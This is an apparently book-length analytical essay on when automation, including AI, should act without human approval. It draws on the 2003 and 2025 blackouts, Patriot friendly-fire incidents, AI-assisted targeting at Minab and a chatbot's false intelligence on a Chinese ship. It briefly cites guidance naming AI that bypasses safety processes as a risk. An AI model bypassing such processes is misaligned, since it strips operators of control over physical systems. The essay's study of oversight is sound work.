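The 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario. It began on the grid around Cleveland and Akron, Ohio, which was run by the utility FirstEnergy. At 1:31 p.m. a large power plant there shut down, so FirstEnergy had to import more power. At 2:14 p.m. FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing a single event. The control system kept collecting correct data but no longer alerted anyone to changes, and it had no alarm to signal that the alarm software had failed.

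When the main server failed at 2:41, a backup server took over its programs, including the stalled alarm program, and failed 13 minutes later. Operators' screens, which normally refreshed every one to three seconds, sometimes took 59 seconds. The company's computer staff received automatic messages about the servers and restarted the main one by 3:08. They thought they had fixed the problem, but they did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working.

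Three major lines then failed because they touched trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. The first failed at 3:05, while carrying only 44% of its rated load, and the others failed at 3:32 and 3:41. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines, which heated up and sagged.

Other people had correct information. A neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, phoned at 2:32 about a brief fault on a shared line, but FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm and dismissed the report. A nuclear plant called three times about strange voltages, and one FirstEnergy operator suggested that it might be "somebody else's problem".

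The regional coordinator, MISO, should have been an independent check. Shortly after noon, one of its analysts switched off the automatic runs of its computer model of the grid to correct an error. The analyst corrected the error but forgot to switch them back on and went to lunch. When MISO restarted the runs at about 2:40, the model failed again because it had the wrong status for another line. It was fully working again at 4:04, two minutes before the blackout began to spread out of control.

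At about 3:45, FirstEnergy's shift supervisor told a manager that they seemed to be losing the system. The company still did not declare an emergency or cut off customers. The task force calculated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05:57 could have prevented the wider blackout. That was about 12% of FirstEnergy's demand that afternoon and 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts the blackout affected.

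FirstEnergy would have found this hard to do quickly. It had no automatic scheme for cutting off customers when the voltage fell, and it could disconnect only a few of them remotely. It would have had to send out staff to disconnect the rest.

About 60 minutes passed between the first tree contact and 4:05:57. With working alarms, FirstEnergy could have noticed the first failure almost at once. If it then needed the full 30 minutes that the rules allowed to secure the grid, the intervention window would have been roughly 60 − 30 = 30 minutes. In fact it took about 40 minutes to recognise the emergency, so on the same assumption the window was roughly 60 − (40 + 30) = −10 minutes. A faster response at 3:45 might still have worked, but FirstEnergy would have had to cut off more customers with each line it lost.

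### How relays spread the failure

A relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line at 4:05:57, although the line had not touched anything, because an overload looked like a short circuit. The relay divided the voltage by the current, and a low result normally means that current is escaping through a fault. The voltage at one end of the line had fallen to about 91% of normal while the current had risen to 120% of the line's rating, so the ratio was 0.91 ÷ 1.2 = 0.76, about a quarter below its value at normal voltage and full rated load. That was low enough for the relay to register a distant fault.

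The relay worked as designed. It acted on its zone 3 setting, a backup for faults far beyond the line itself. Between 4:06 and 4:11, relays on such settings disconnected another 13 important lines. Each disconnection moved power onto other lines, whose relays then responded in the same way. Starting at 4:10:36, these disconnections separated the north-east from the rest of the eastern grid in about ten seconds. By 4:13, more than 508 generators at 265 power plants had shut down.

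Without the zone 3 settings, the overloaded lines might have lasted much longer. One smaller line carried 160% to 180% of its normal load for about 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree. The task force thought a delay of 15 minutes to an hour might have let people recognise the problem and act. The relays shortened the time people had to contain the blackout, though they did not start it. This is an example of tight coupling, because the devices that protected each line also passed the overload to the next one.

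After 4:05:57, people were too slow to intervene, but the report is inconsistent about whether an automatic system could have helped. One passage rules it out. Another suggests that if north-east Ohio had had a system that automatically cut off customers when voltage fell, it might have cut off enough of them three minutes later to reduce or stop the overloads that followed.

Relays also helped end the blackout. Some disconnected long lines in Pennsylvania early, which separated the failing area from the part of the grid that survived. Emergency disconnection of some customers helped keep most of New England supplied. It was less effective elsewhere, partly because many generators were set to shut down before enough customers had been cut off to restore the balance between supply and demand. Engineers had set each device to protect its own equipment, and nobody had checked how all the settings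 would work together.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The 2025 blackout left more than 50 million people without power, and this time the voltage rose instead of falling. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the first blackout of its kind in Europe. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives more of the panel's timeline.

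| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power swings back and forth across the grid in two episodes, and operators calm it |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in several regions |
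| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | Both countries' grids collapse |

Operators had calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain. These agreed measures worked, but they also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. The voltage was still within limits at 12:32.

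Many wind and solar plants then made the voltage rise worse. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. A solar plant that absorbed 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 megawatts would absorb only 10 units at 50 megawatts, even if the voltage was already too high. In the last minute and a half, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts, and the voltage rose. Relays then disconnected generators to protect them from the high voltage. Those generators stopped absorbing reactive power too, so the voltage rose further and more relays acted.

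Spain had *shunt reactors*, large coils that could have lowered the voltage by absorbing reactive power, but operators had to connect them by hand. They had disconnected some a few minutes earlier, when the swings briefly pulled the voltage down. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest.

The grid also had little margin for voltage spikes, because Spain allowed its main lines to reach 435 kilovolts at times and the rules required some generators to stay connected only up to that level. Some generators were set to disconnect at even lower voltages and did so immediately, with no delay to let a brief spike pass. Small rooftop solar systems also disconnected, and grid operators could not monitor or control most of them.

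Emergency disconnection started as designed but did not stop the collapse. Its designers had planned for a power shortage, in which cutting off customers brings demand back in line with supply. The underlying problem here was high voltage, and cutting off customers tends to raise the voltage further because it lightens the load on the lines. Automation can respond in time and still apply the wrong remedy if its designers did not foresee the kind of failure.

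### An hour in 2003, 84 seconds in 2025

In 2003 people had enough time, but FirstEnergy's operators could not see what was happening. In 2025 the collapse took 84 seconds from the start of the voltage rise. If an operator in Spain had noticed the rise in 10 seconds, taken 30 seconds to decide and needed 60 seconds to connect more reactors, the intervention window would have been 84 − 100 = −16 seconds. If the operator had noticed nothing until the disconnection near Granada, 27 seconds before the collapse, the window would have been 27 − 90 = −63 seconds, even with instant detection.

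Starting the count half an hour earlier, when the power swings began, makes the time to respond look ample, but only in hindsight, because the operators were then busy solving a different problem. Process engineers also disagree about when to start the count.

The two blackouts therefore call for different remedies. FirstEnergy needed working alarms, drills and a quick way to cut off customers. The European panel recommended controlling the reactors automatically, because manual control had been too slow. It also recommended larger reserves of reactive power and generators that respond to voltage. Its simulations indicated that larger reserves could have prevented the collapse.

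Investigators struggled to learn why some generators shut down in both blackouts. In 2003, they received no useful information about the cause for 40% of the generators that shut down. In 2025, according to Power Magazine, small wind and solar units with 208 megawatts of output cut back quickly or disconnected for unknown reasons shortly before the collapse. A badly set relay can go unnoticed for years and then leave no evidence of what it did.

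### What comes back with the power

Portugal fully restored its grid about 12 hours after the 2025 collapse, and Spain restored its transmission grid after about 15 and a half. In 2003, parts of the United States had no power for four days, and Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Restarting a grid is difficult because most power plants need electricity to start. In Spain, several attempts to restart regions from their own plants failed, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Some local network companies and power plants also lost their phone lines.

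A blackout is reversible within hours or days, although the work and sales it prevents may be lost for good. Estimates of the 2003 blackout's cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

A blackout may do permanent harm even if the grid is back to normal the same day, because people can die while the power is out. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated in *Lights Out* (2012) that the 2003 blackout caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City alone. Someone who depends on a breathing machine at home may survive only as long as its battery lasts.

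Destroyed equipment falls between the two. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and a utility can wait years for a new one. If a storm or fault ruins several at once, spares and other routes may keep most customers supplied, but the grid has less in reserve until replacements arrive.

The main argument for letting relays act alone is that this lowers the risk of damage that takes years to repair, in return for a higher risk of a reversible blackout. Disconnecting a healthy transformer by mistake may leave a town without power for two hours, but if a relay waits for an operator while a fault burns out the transformer, the utility may be short of one for two years. In 2003, most of the generators that shut themselves down were in good condition to help restart the grid. The trade-off is a good one for each piece of equipment, but it becomes worse when a thousand relays disconnect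 equipment at the same moment.

### AI in control rooms

*Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) notes that AI has been part of energy systems for decades and that language models are a newer addition. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning that improves forecasts and gives operators real-time recommendations. NREL, a US national laboratory, has written about eGridGPT, a generative AI model for the electric grid.

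Part of AI's appeal is that operators have too much to read. Kroposki notes that even ordinary weather can set off large numbers of alarms, and CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, lists data overload among the problems that AI might ease. A program that picked out the few alarms that mattered would help operators detect problems sooner. But if the program had relied on FirstEnergy's stalled alarm software, it would have had no alarms to sort. To help, it would have needed its own source of data, such as the measurements that still reached the neighbouring utilities.

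Official guidance is cautious. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards, has published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. According to the American Public Power Association, the paper notes the surge of new products and the growing complexity of the grid. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries, covers AI in systems that run physical equipment. The risks it lists include models that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety processes.

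Drift is a concern on a grid that changes as quickly as Spain's, because a model trained on years with few solar plants could misjudge how the voltage behaves on a sunny day with many. It would also have had no earlier European collapse from high voltage to learn from.

The equipment that may therefore switch parts of the grid without approval is conventional automation: relays, emergency disconnection and automatic generation control. AI models are mostly used to give advice. In North American control rooms, NERC-certified operators make the decisions, and no transmission operator appears to have announced that it lets a language model disconnect a line by itself.

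That boundary could weaken without any change in the rules. An operator who has 60 seconds to accept an AI's switching plan can hardly check it against a model of the whole grid, while one who has an hour, as FirstEnergy's operators did, could test it in a simulation first.

### Forecasting, dispatch and emergency protection

The scores below use the earlier scale, where 5 is safest, and apply to an AI system whose output takes effect without a person's approval. *Dispatch* means deciding how much power each plant should produce.

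| Criterion | Forecasting | Dispatch | Emergency protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to harm | 4: usually hours, because operators forecast ahead and keep plants in reserve | 3: usually minutes, but a sudden change can shift the voltage in seconds | 1: under a second |
| Observability | 5: actual demand soon shows the error | 3: operators measure large plants every few seconds, but many small ones not at all | 2: a wrong setting can stay hidden until an emergency |
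| Override speed | 4: operators can replace a forecast or call on reserves | 3: operators can send new instructions, though plants take time to respond | 1: the relay has acted before anyone knows |
| Reversibility | 4: most errors cost money, but one during a severe shortage can contribute to a blackout | 3: a new instruction corrects most errors, but a blackout can kill | 2: crews can reconnect a line, but not repair a burnt-out transformer |

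If a task must score at least 3 on every criterion, AI should do forecasting first, and dispatch barely passes. Forecasting's high scores depend on operators having reserve power. Kroposki's figures for the Texas winter storm of February 2021 show a forecast extreme winter peak of 67 gigawatts and actual demand of 69. Forecasters are most likely to be wrong in unusual conditions, which is also when operators have the least power to spare.

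Emergency protection fails every criterion, yet engineers automated it long ago because people cannot act in time, the same reason doctors automated defibrillators. The need for speed justifies automation, but not necessarily AI. A relay with a fixed rule is easy to test, and the failures of 2003 and 2025 came largely from incompatible settings. AI could be more useful for searching thousands of settings for conflicts before an emergency. Engineers would have weeks to check each proposed change, and the relay would still do the switching.

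An operating envelope for dispatch could limit how quickly an AI changes output. If the AI may change the total output of its plants by at most 20 megawatts a minute, and operators need ten minutes to notice a mistake and take over, the largest error is 200 megawatts. An error of that size should normally be manageable, since the grid was still secure an hour and a half after a 597-megawatt Ohio plant shut down at the start of the 2003 events.

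As with trading agents, a limit on each system is not enough if many of them react alike. Ten dispatch systems built on one model could make the same mistake and remove 2,000 megawatts in those ten minutes, close to the 2,500 megawatts Spain lost before its grid collapsed. The grid operator would also have to cap their combined rate of change.

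## Military systems: Patriot, AI-assisted targeting and nuclear launch

Nobody can undo a missile strike, whereas a utility can usually restore power within hours or days of a relay's mistake, so a rule based on reversibility would leave the use of force until last. Armed forces did not follow that order. By 2018, at least 30 countries had defensive weapons that could choose and attack targets by themselves while a person supervised, according to a briefing by Scharre (2018), a researcher at the Center for a New American Security.

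One of these weapons, the US Army's Patriot, shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, and investigators documented both accidents in some detail. Patriot's software followed fixed rules. Militaries mostly use today's AI to help people find targets and interpret intelligence, and there is much less evidence about its mistakes.

### Why Patriot has an automatic mode

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and launchers for missiles that intercept aircraft or other missiles. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the operator is in the loop and must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the operator is on the loop, and the battery fires unless someone stops it. An operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

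Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistaken identity is more likely. In the 1980s, the Army therefore initially told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews began using it in the 1991 Gulf War, against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. Hawley explains that such an engagement is too complex and fast for a person to take part in directly.

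An operator has even less time for each missile when several arrive together. Suppose a battery detects the missiles 100 seconds before impact and has to launch its interceptors at least 30 seconds before impact, which leaves 70 seconds. If the operator needs 20 seconds to check and approve each launch, the battery can deal with only three missiles, because the fourth approval would come after 80 seconds.

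Failing to fire can also kill people. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to engage a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia.

### The Tornado, March 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed, killing both men on board the Tornado.

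The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Patriot software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world rather than just the ones Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit had no warning light for some such failures. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used a simpler, unencrypted identification code, but the Patriot battery had not loaded it.

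Other people could have told the crew that the aircraft was friendly. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio link to a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a better picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado.

The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The Army had instead trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had taught them little about false alarms.

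According to the inquiry, the crew decided to launch. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, however, judges that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the accident. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the crew's decision amounted to accepting the software's classification. Hawley writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

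### The F/A-18, April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a chance to check targets before Patriot fired again. Hawley explains that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The software could still select a target, but it could not fire a missile until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, which the director did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that uses its own seeker to find the target near the end of its flight. The seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot, Nathan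 White.

The commanders had added a human decision to the launch process, but the switch for approving a launch was also used for getting ready, so the director approved one without intending to.

An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the director, who could have aborted the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

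### Two aircraft in 41,000 flights

Patriot performed well in its main role, defending against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, found that batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

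Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days, so there was roughly one accident per 20,000 flights. But the batteries engaged only 11 targets, and two of those, or 18%, were friendly. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same two mistakes would have made up 0.2% of engagements. The board concluded that a largely automatic procedure, suited to heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for a war with over 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. A good record against one mix of targets can therefore be weak evidence of safety against another.

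People made the same kind of mistake in that war. An American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, responded to the second accident by forbidding them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so Hawley thinks the order took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, which he attributes to luck. If it had, more people might have died under the new rule than under the old one. The Air Force still had this authority in 2017.

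The Army added more checks to the decision chain, and trainees began to practise questioning the system's classifications. But the Army did not lengthen the training much, and Hawley reports that crews still made similar mistakes when tests departed from the script. After reviewing the British inquiry, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its identification equipment with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of failure. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the identification system, which had also performed poorly in exercises, and giving operators more control over major actions.

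The Army could have learned much of this earlier. Crews reported near misses in 1991, and Hawley warned in a 1992 paper about the dangers of relying on the automatic mode. One of the Army's technical investigators later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003. The investigation of White's death was not released for more than 20 months, according to a December 2004 press report in the AI Incident Database. The case for handing sectors over to AI in sequence assumes that early users learn from their mistakes and tell others, but the Army had 12 years of warnings and acted on few of them.

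### How much damage before a person regains control

Weapons fail whether or not a person approves each shot. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that the important difference between weapons that need this approval and weapons that don't is how much a failing weapon can destroy before someone corrects it, which he calls its *damage potential*. This depends on the weapon's task, where it operates, its rate of fire, ammunition and range, and how long a person takes to stop it. Armed forces also have to add up the damage potential of all weapons of the same type, because those weapons probably share the same software faults.

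Suppose a fault makes a battery with 16 interceptors fire at friendly aircraft every 15 seconds. A person in the loop approves one bad shot, sees the result and refuses the rest. A person on the loop takes just under a minute to notice and halt the battery. The last column assumes that the fault appears in 60 batteries at once, roughly the number in Iraq in 2003.

| Control | Bad shots from one battery | Bad shots from 60 batteries |
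|---|---|---|
| In the loop | 1 | 60 |
| On the loop | 4 | 240 |
| Out of the loop | 16 | 960 |

Human approval may not prevent the first mistake, and Scharre does not claim that it will. He describes the person as a fail-safe who limits the damage, which fits the 2003 shootdowns better than the idea that an operator catches errors in advance. People failed to prevent either shootdown, but each accident destroyed one aircraft, and after the second the Air Force stopped all the batteries from firing on their own authority.

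Scharre's damage potential resembles the unrecovered-loss formula without its last term, the share of the loss that nobody can recover. That share is close to 1 for most uses of force, so an armed force can reduce the loss from a faulty weapon only by limiting what the weapon can do or by stopping it sooner.

The argument concerns only safety. Scharre assumes the weapon can do its job lawfully under most conditions, and tells armed forces to weigh the added risk against the disadvantage of keeping a person in the loop. That disadvantage could be decisive for a battery facing 20 missiles at once. Hawley agrees that defending against such an attack requires a high level of automation, and warns that operators who trust the machine too little could prevent it from responding in time. But the Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* points out that the danger of hitting their own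 forces at machine speed gives armed forces a reason to keep people in the decision.

### A Chinese ship and a chatbot

In September 2026, CNN reported that a false intelligence report had nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier that year. An analyst had used an AI chatbot that misidentified the ship's cargo as nuclear weapons components, according to The Straits Times' summary of the story, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the intelligence report "almost started a war". Officials discovered the mistake and called off the operation.

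Keating (2026) reports in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that military aircraft were already in the air by then. Keating adds that CNN did not explain how the analyst had used the chatbot or how officials found the error. CNN also did not say what the ship was really carrying. It is therefore unclear whether the chatbot invented the identification, misread a document or repeated someone else's mistake, and whether a routine check caught the error or somebody happened to notice it.

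The time available probably helped, because a military force needs time to prepare a boarding and can turn back at any point before its people reach the ship. A firefight on the deck would have been much harder to undo.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to explain how uncertain their evidence is. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where information came from. That lowers observability for people further up the chain, who see a finished report and may not know that a chatbot contributed to it.

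### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was an American war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

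The best-supported explanation is an outdated record. Chennamkulath (2026) writes in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed but the military had not adequately updated its intelligence on it. Keating also considers outdated data the likely cause.

AI's part is less clear. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven, the Pentagon's AI-assisted command system made by Palantir, recommended the school site as a target. The newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review. Officials involved in the review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. This is a weaker claim than the newsletter's headline because it makes AI one cause among several. EconoTimes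 reports that the unpublished inquiry leaves AI's role unresolved. A system that only passed on an old database entry would have contributed much less to the error than one that ranked the school above other sites or discouraged analysts from looking at newer images.

David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, though he was not reporting the inquiry's findings. In September, The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reported that the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike.

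### What the approvals contributed

People took part in the decision in at least three of these four cases, and probably in all of them.

| Case | Who approved | What they relied on | Outcome | AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | The battery's crew, in about a minute | A missile symbol and the lack of a reply | They fired | None: the software followed fixed rules |
| F/A-18 | The tactical director, without intending to | A false missile track | A launcher fired | None, as above |
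| Chinese ship | Officials preparing to board | A false intelligence report | They called it off | A chatbot misidentified the cargo, but how the analyst used it is unknown |
| Minab | Probably a person, though the US has not confirmed it | An outdated record of the site | The missiles hit a school | Maven reportedly recommended the site, but its share in the error is unknown |

Approval prevented harm only in the case of the ship, where somebody obtained correct information in time. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide but no independent source of information. At Minab, planners might have learned the truth from a recent satellite image, but nobody has published how long they spent assessing the school or what they looked at.

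The information reviewers use to check a target matters more than their approval. Keating reports that US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. If 1% of the records behind such a list were out of date, ten targets would be wrong. Reviewers who compared each record with new images and caught 90% of the errors would leave one wrong target, while people or an AI rechecking only the same records would leave all ten, however carefully they did it. Palantir has since changed Maven so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation, and US Central Command has added its own AI checks. Whether these changes help depends largely on whether the checks use newer or separate information.

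Approval can also become a formality when people stop checking automation that is usually right, as happens in other fields. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that early in the Gaza war, soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected Hamas members, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10% of the time. If so, a list of 100 people could include ten misidentified people, and quick approval would remove few of them.

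Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover defences that have to react at once. Five seconds would give an operator a chance to stop an obvious mistake. But the Patriot crew had about a minute and still fired on the Tornado, because nothing they saw in that time contradicted the software.

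Better targeting could in principle save civilians, which would be a reason to adopt AI sooner, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined the early use of AI in US targeting in Somalia. Civilian harm rose after AI was introduced, and the investigation found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The rise does not prove that AI caused the harm, because the number and type of strikes can change for other reasons.

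### Petrov and the 2024 statement

One night in September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false and did not report it as an attack. He had reasons from outside the software to doubt it. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than the five missiles the system had reported. He also knew that the system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch.

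He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might also have rejected the warning. Keating is appropriately cautious in saying that people "sometimes" credit him with saving the world.

In November 2024, the US and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is a political commitment with no way to check whether either side keeps it. It also covers only the launch decision, so AI can still contribute to the warnings and intelligence that leaders receive beforehand. A president could therefore keep full control of the decision and still launch because of an AI system's mistake. Keating uses the Chinese ship to show how large this gap is.

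### Why a short deadline does not settle the matter

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and less if launched from a submarine near the coast. Leaders who want to launch their own land-based missiles before an attack destroys them may therefore have only minutes to decide. A similar shortage of time is a reason to automate missile defence.

A crew that waits too long to fire an interceptor may lose people it could have saved. Nuclear retaliation is different because it does not protect anyone from the missiles already in flight. A leader can wait and still retaliate if some weapons survive, but cannot recall missiles launched on a false warning. Waiting therefore has a large quasi-option value. The hospital in the earlier example let software disconnect a server but not delete the data for a similar reason.

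Acting on a warning is more dangerous because real attacks are rare. Suppose a warning system raises a convincing false alarm once every 20 years, and a real attack comes once every 1,000 years. Over 1,000 years, 50 of the 51 alarms would be false, and a machine that launched at every alarm would start a nuclear war at the first false one.

### The case for automatic retaliation

The opposing argument is that automatic retaliation would strengthen deterrence. Suppose a country and its enemy both believe that a surprise attack could kill the country's leaders and cut its communications before anyone orders a response. The enemy might then be tempted to strike first in a crisis. If retaliation were automatic, striking first would gain the enemy nothing, so war would be less likely. The country's leaders would also feel less pressure to launch at the first warning, because the response would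 not depend on their survival.

The Soviet Union acted on this reasoning when it built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. By most accounts, once someone had activated the system, it would pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if it detected signs of nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, so a person would still have made the final decision. New weapons could make the argument more attractive. The Arms Control Association warns that autonomous swarms or stealthy craft could threaten, or seem to threaten, nuclear forces and command systems.

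But a country can get most of the deterrent effect in other ways. Submarines at sea are hard to destroy in a first strike, so their crews can retaliate hours or days later, after the attack is beyond doubt. A government can also decide beforehand who takes command if its leaders die. Both measures leave time for a person to discover that a warning was false.

Automatic retaliation lowers the overall risk only if it prevents more wars than it starts. If it halved the chance of a deliberate attack, from 0.2% to 0.1% a year, it would have to launch by mistake less than once in 1,000 years on average. Nobody could establish that from experience. Even after 40 years without an accident, the true rate could be about 7% a year, because a system with that rate would have about a one in 20 chance of going 40 years without one. Engineers could test the system in simulations, but only against the false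 alarms they had thought of.

### The rules in 2026

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The 2012 version, which Scharre quotes, aims to minimise the "probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to *unintended engagements*, meaning harm to people or objects that US forces did not intend to target.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks are exempt from this review. The exemption fits the reasoning about negative intervention windows, and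 it also covers weapons much like the one that shot down the Tornado.

The directive is a department policy, not a law, so the department can change it without Congress. In July, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and argued for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them.

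In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported that the Pentagon was building weapons and other projects with AI that, according to officials, did not always closely follow its AI guidelines. The projects GAO surveyed included weapons for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

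Meanwhile the Pentagon is trying to adopt such weapons faster. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials plan to nominate its commander by 7 January 2027 and want the command to reach initial capability by 1 October. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if the legislation does not pass.

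The command's mission is to build unmanned systems quickly, cheaply and in large numbers. A person can fly an unmanned drone by remote control, but one pilot for each of 10,000 drones would be expensive, so large numbers create pressure for autonomy. Large numbers also increase the combined damage the drones could do, which worries Scharre. If each drone carries a small charge, none can do much damage alone, but a fault in their shared software could affect all of them.

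International rules are further behind, and no treaty that specifically limits autonomous weapons is yet in force. Countries have discussed these weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on inhumane conventional weapons. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Their expert group had until the end of 2026 to work out elements of a possible agreement. Governments that fear a rival will deploy autonomous weapons first have little reason to hold back alone.

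### Scoring three uses of force

The scores again run from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest, and assume that no person approves the action.

| Criterion | Missile defence | Target selection | Nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to harm | 1: an interceptor can reach an aircraft in well under a minute | 2: a weapon usually arrives minutes to hours after the decision | 2: about half an hour between continents, less from a nearby submarine |
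| Observability | 2: operators see a symbol, which may be false | 1: a wrong target can look right until after the strike | 2: a false warning may look real for most of the time available |
| Override speed | 2: operators can abort an interceptor, but only within seconds | 3: planners can drop a target at any time before launch | 1: nobody can recall the missile |
| Reversibility | 1: the crew of the aircraft dies | 1: the people at the site die | 1: millions may die |

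None of the three systems meets the minimum score of 3 on every criterion, so the rule would keep a person in the loop for each. The criteria measure how easily people can stop or undo harm, but not how large the harm is. Missile defence and nuclear launch both average 1.5, although one mistaken interceptor kills an aircrew and one mistaken nuclear launch could destroy a country. Anyone applying the rule therefore has to consider the size of the harm separately.

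The three systems also differ in how much harm waiting does. If a Patriot battery waits for approval, a missile can reach the people the battery is defending. Most targets on a planner's list will still be there after someone has looked at a new photograph, and a country with submarines at sea can retaliate the next day. The case for automation is therefore good in missile defence, weak in target selection and almost nonexistent in nuclear launch.

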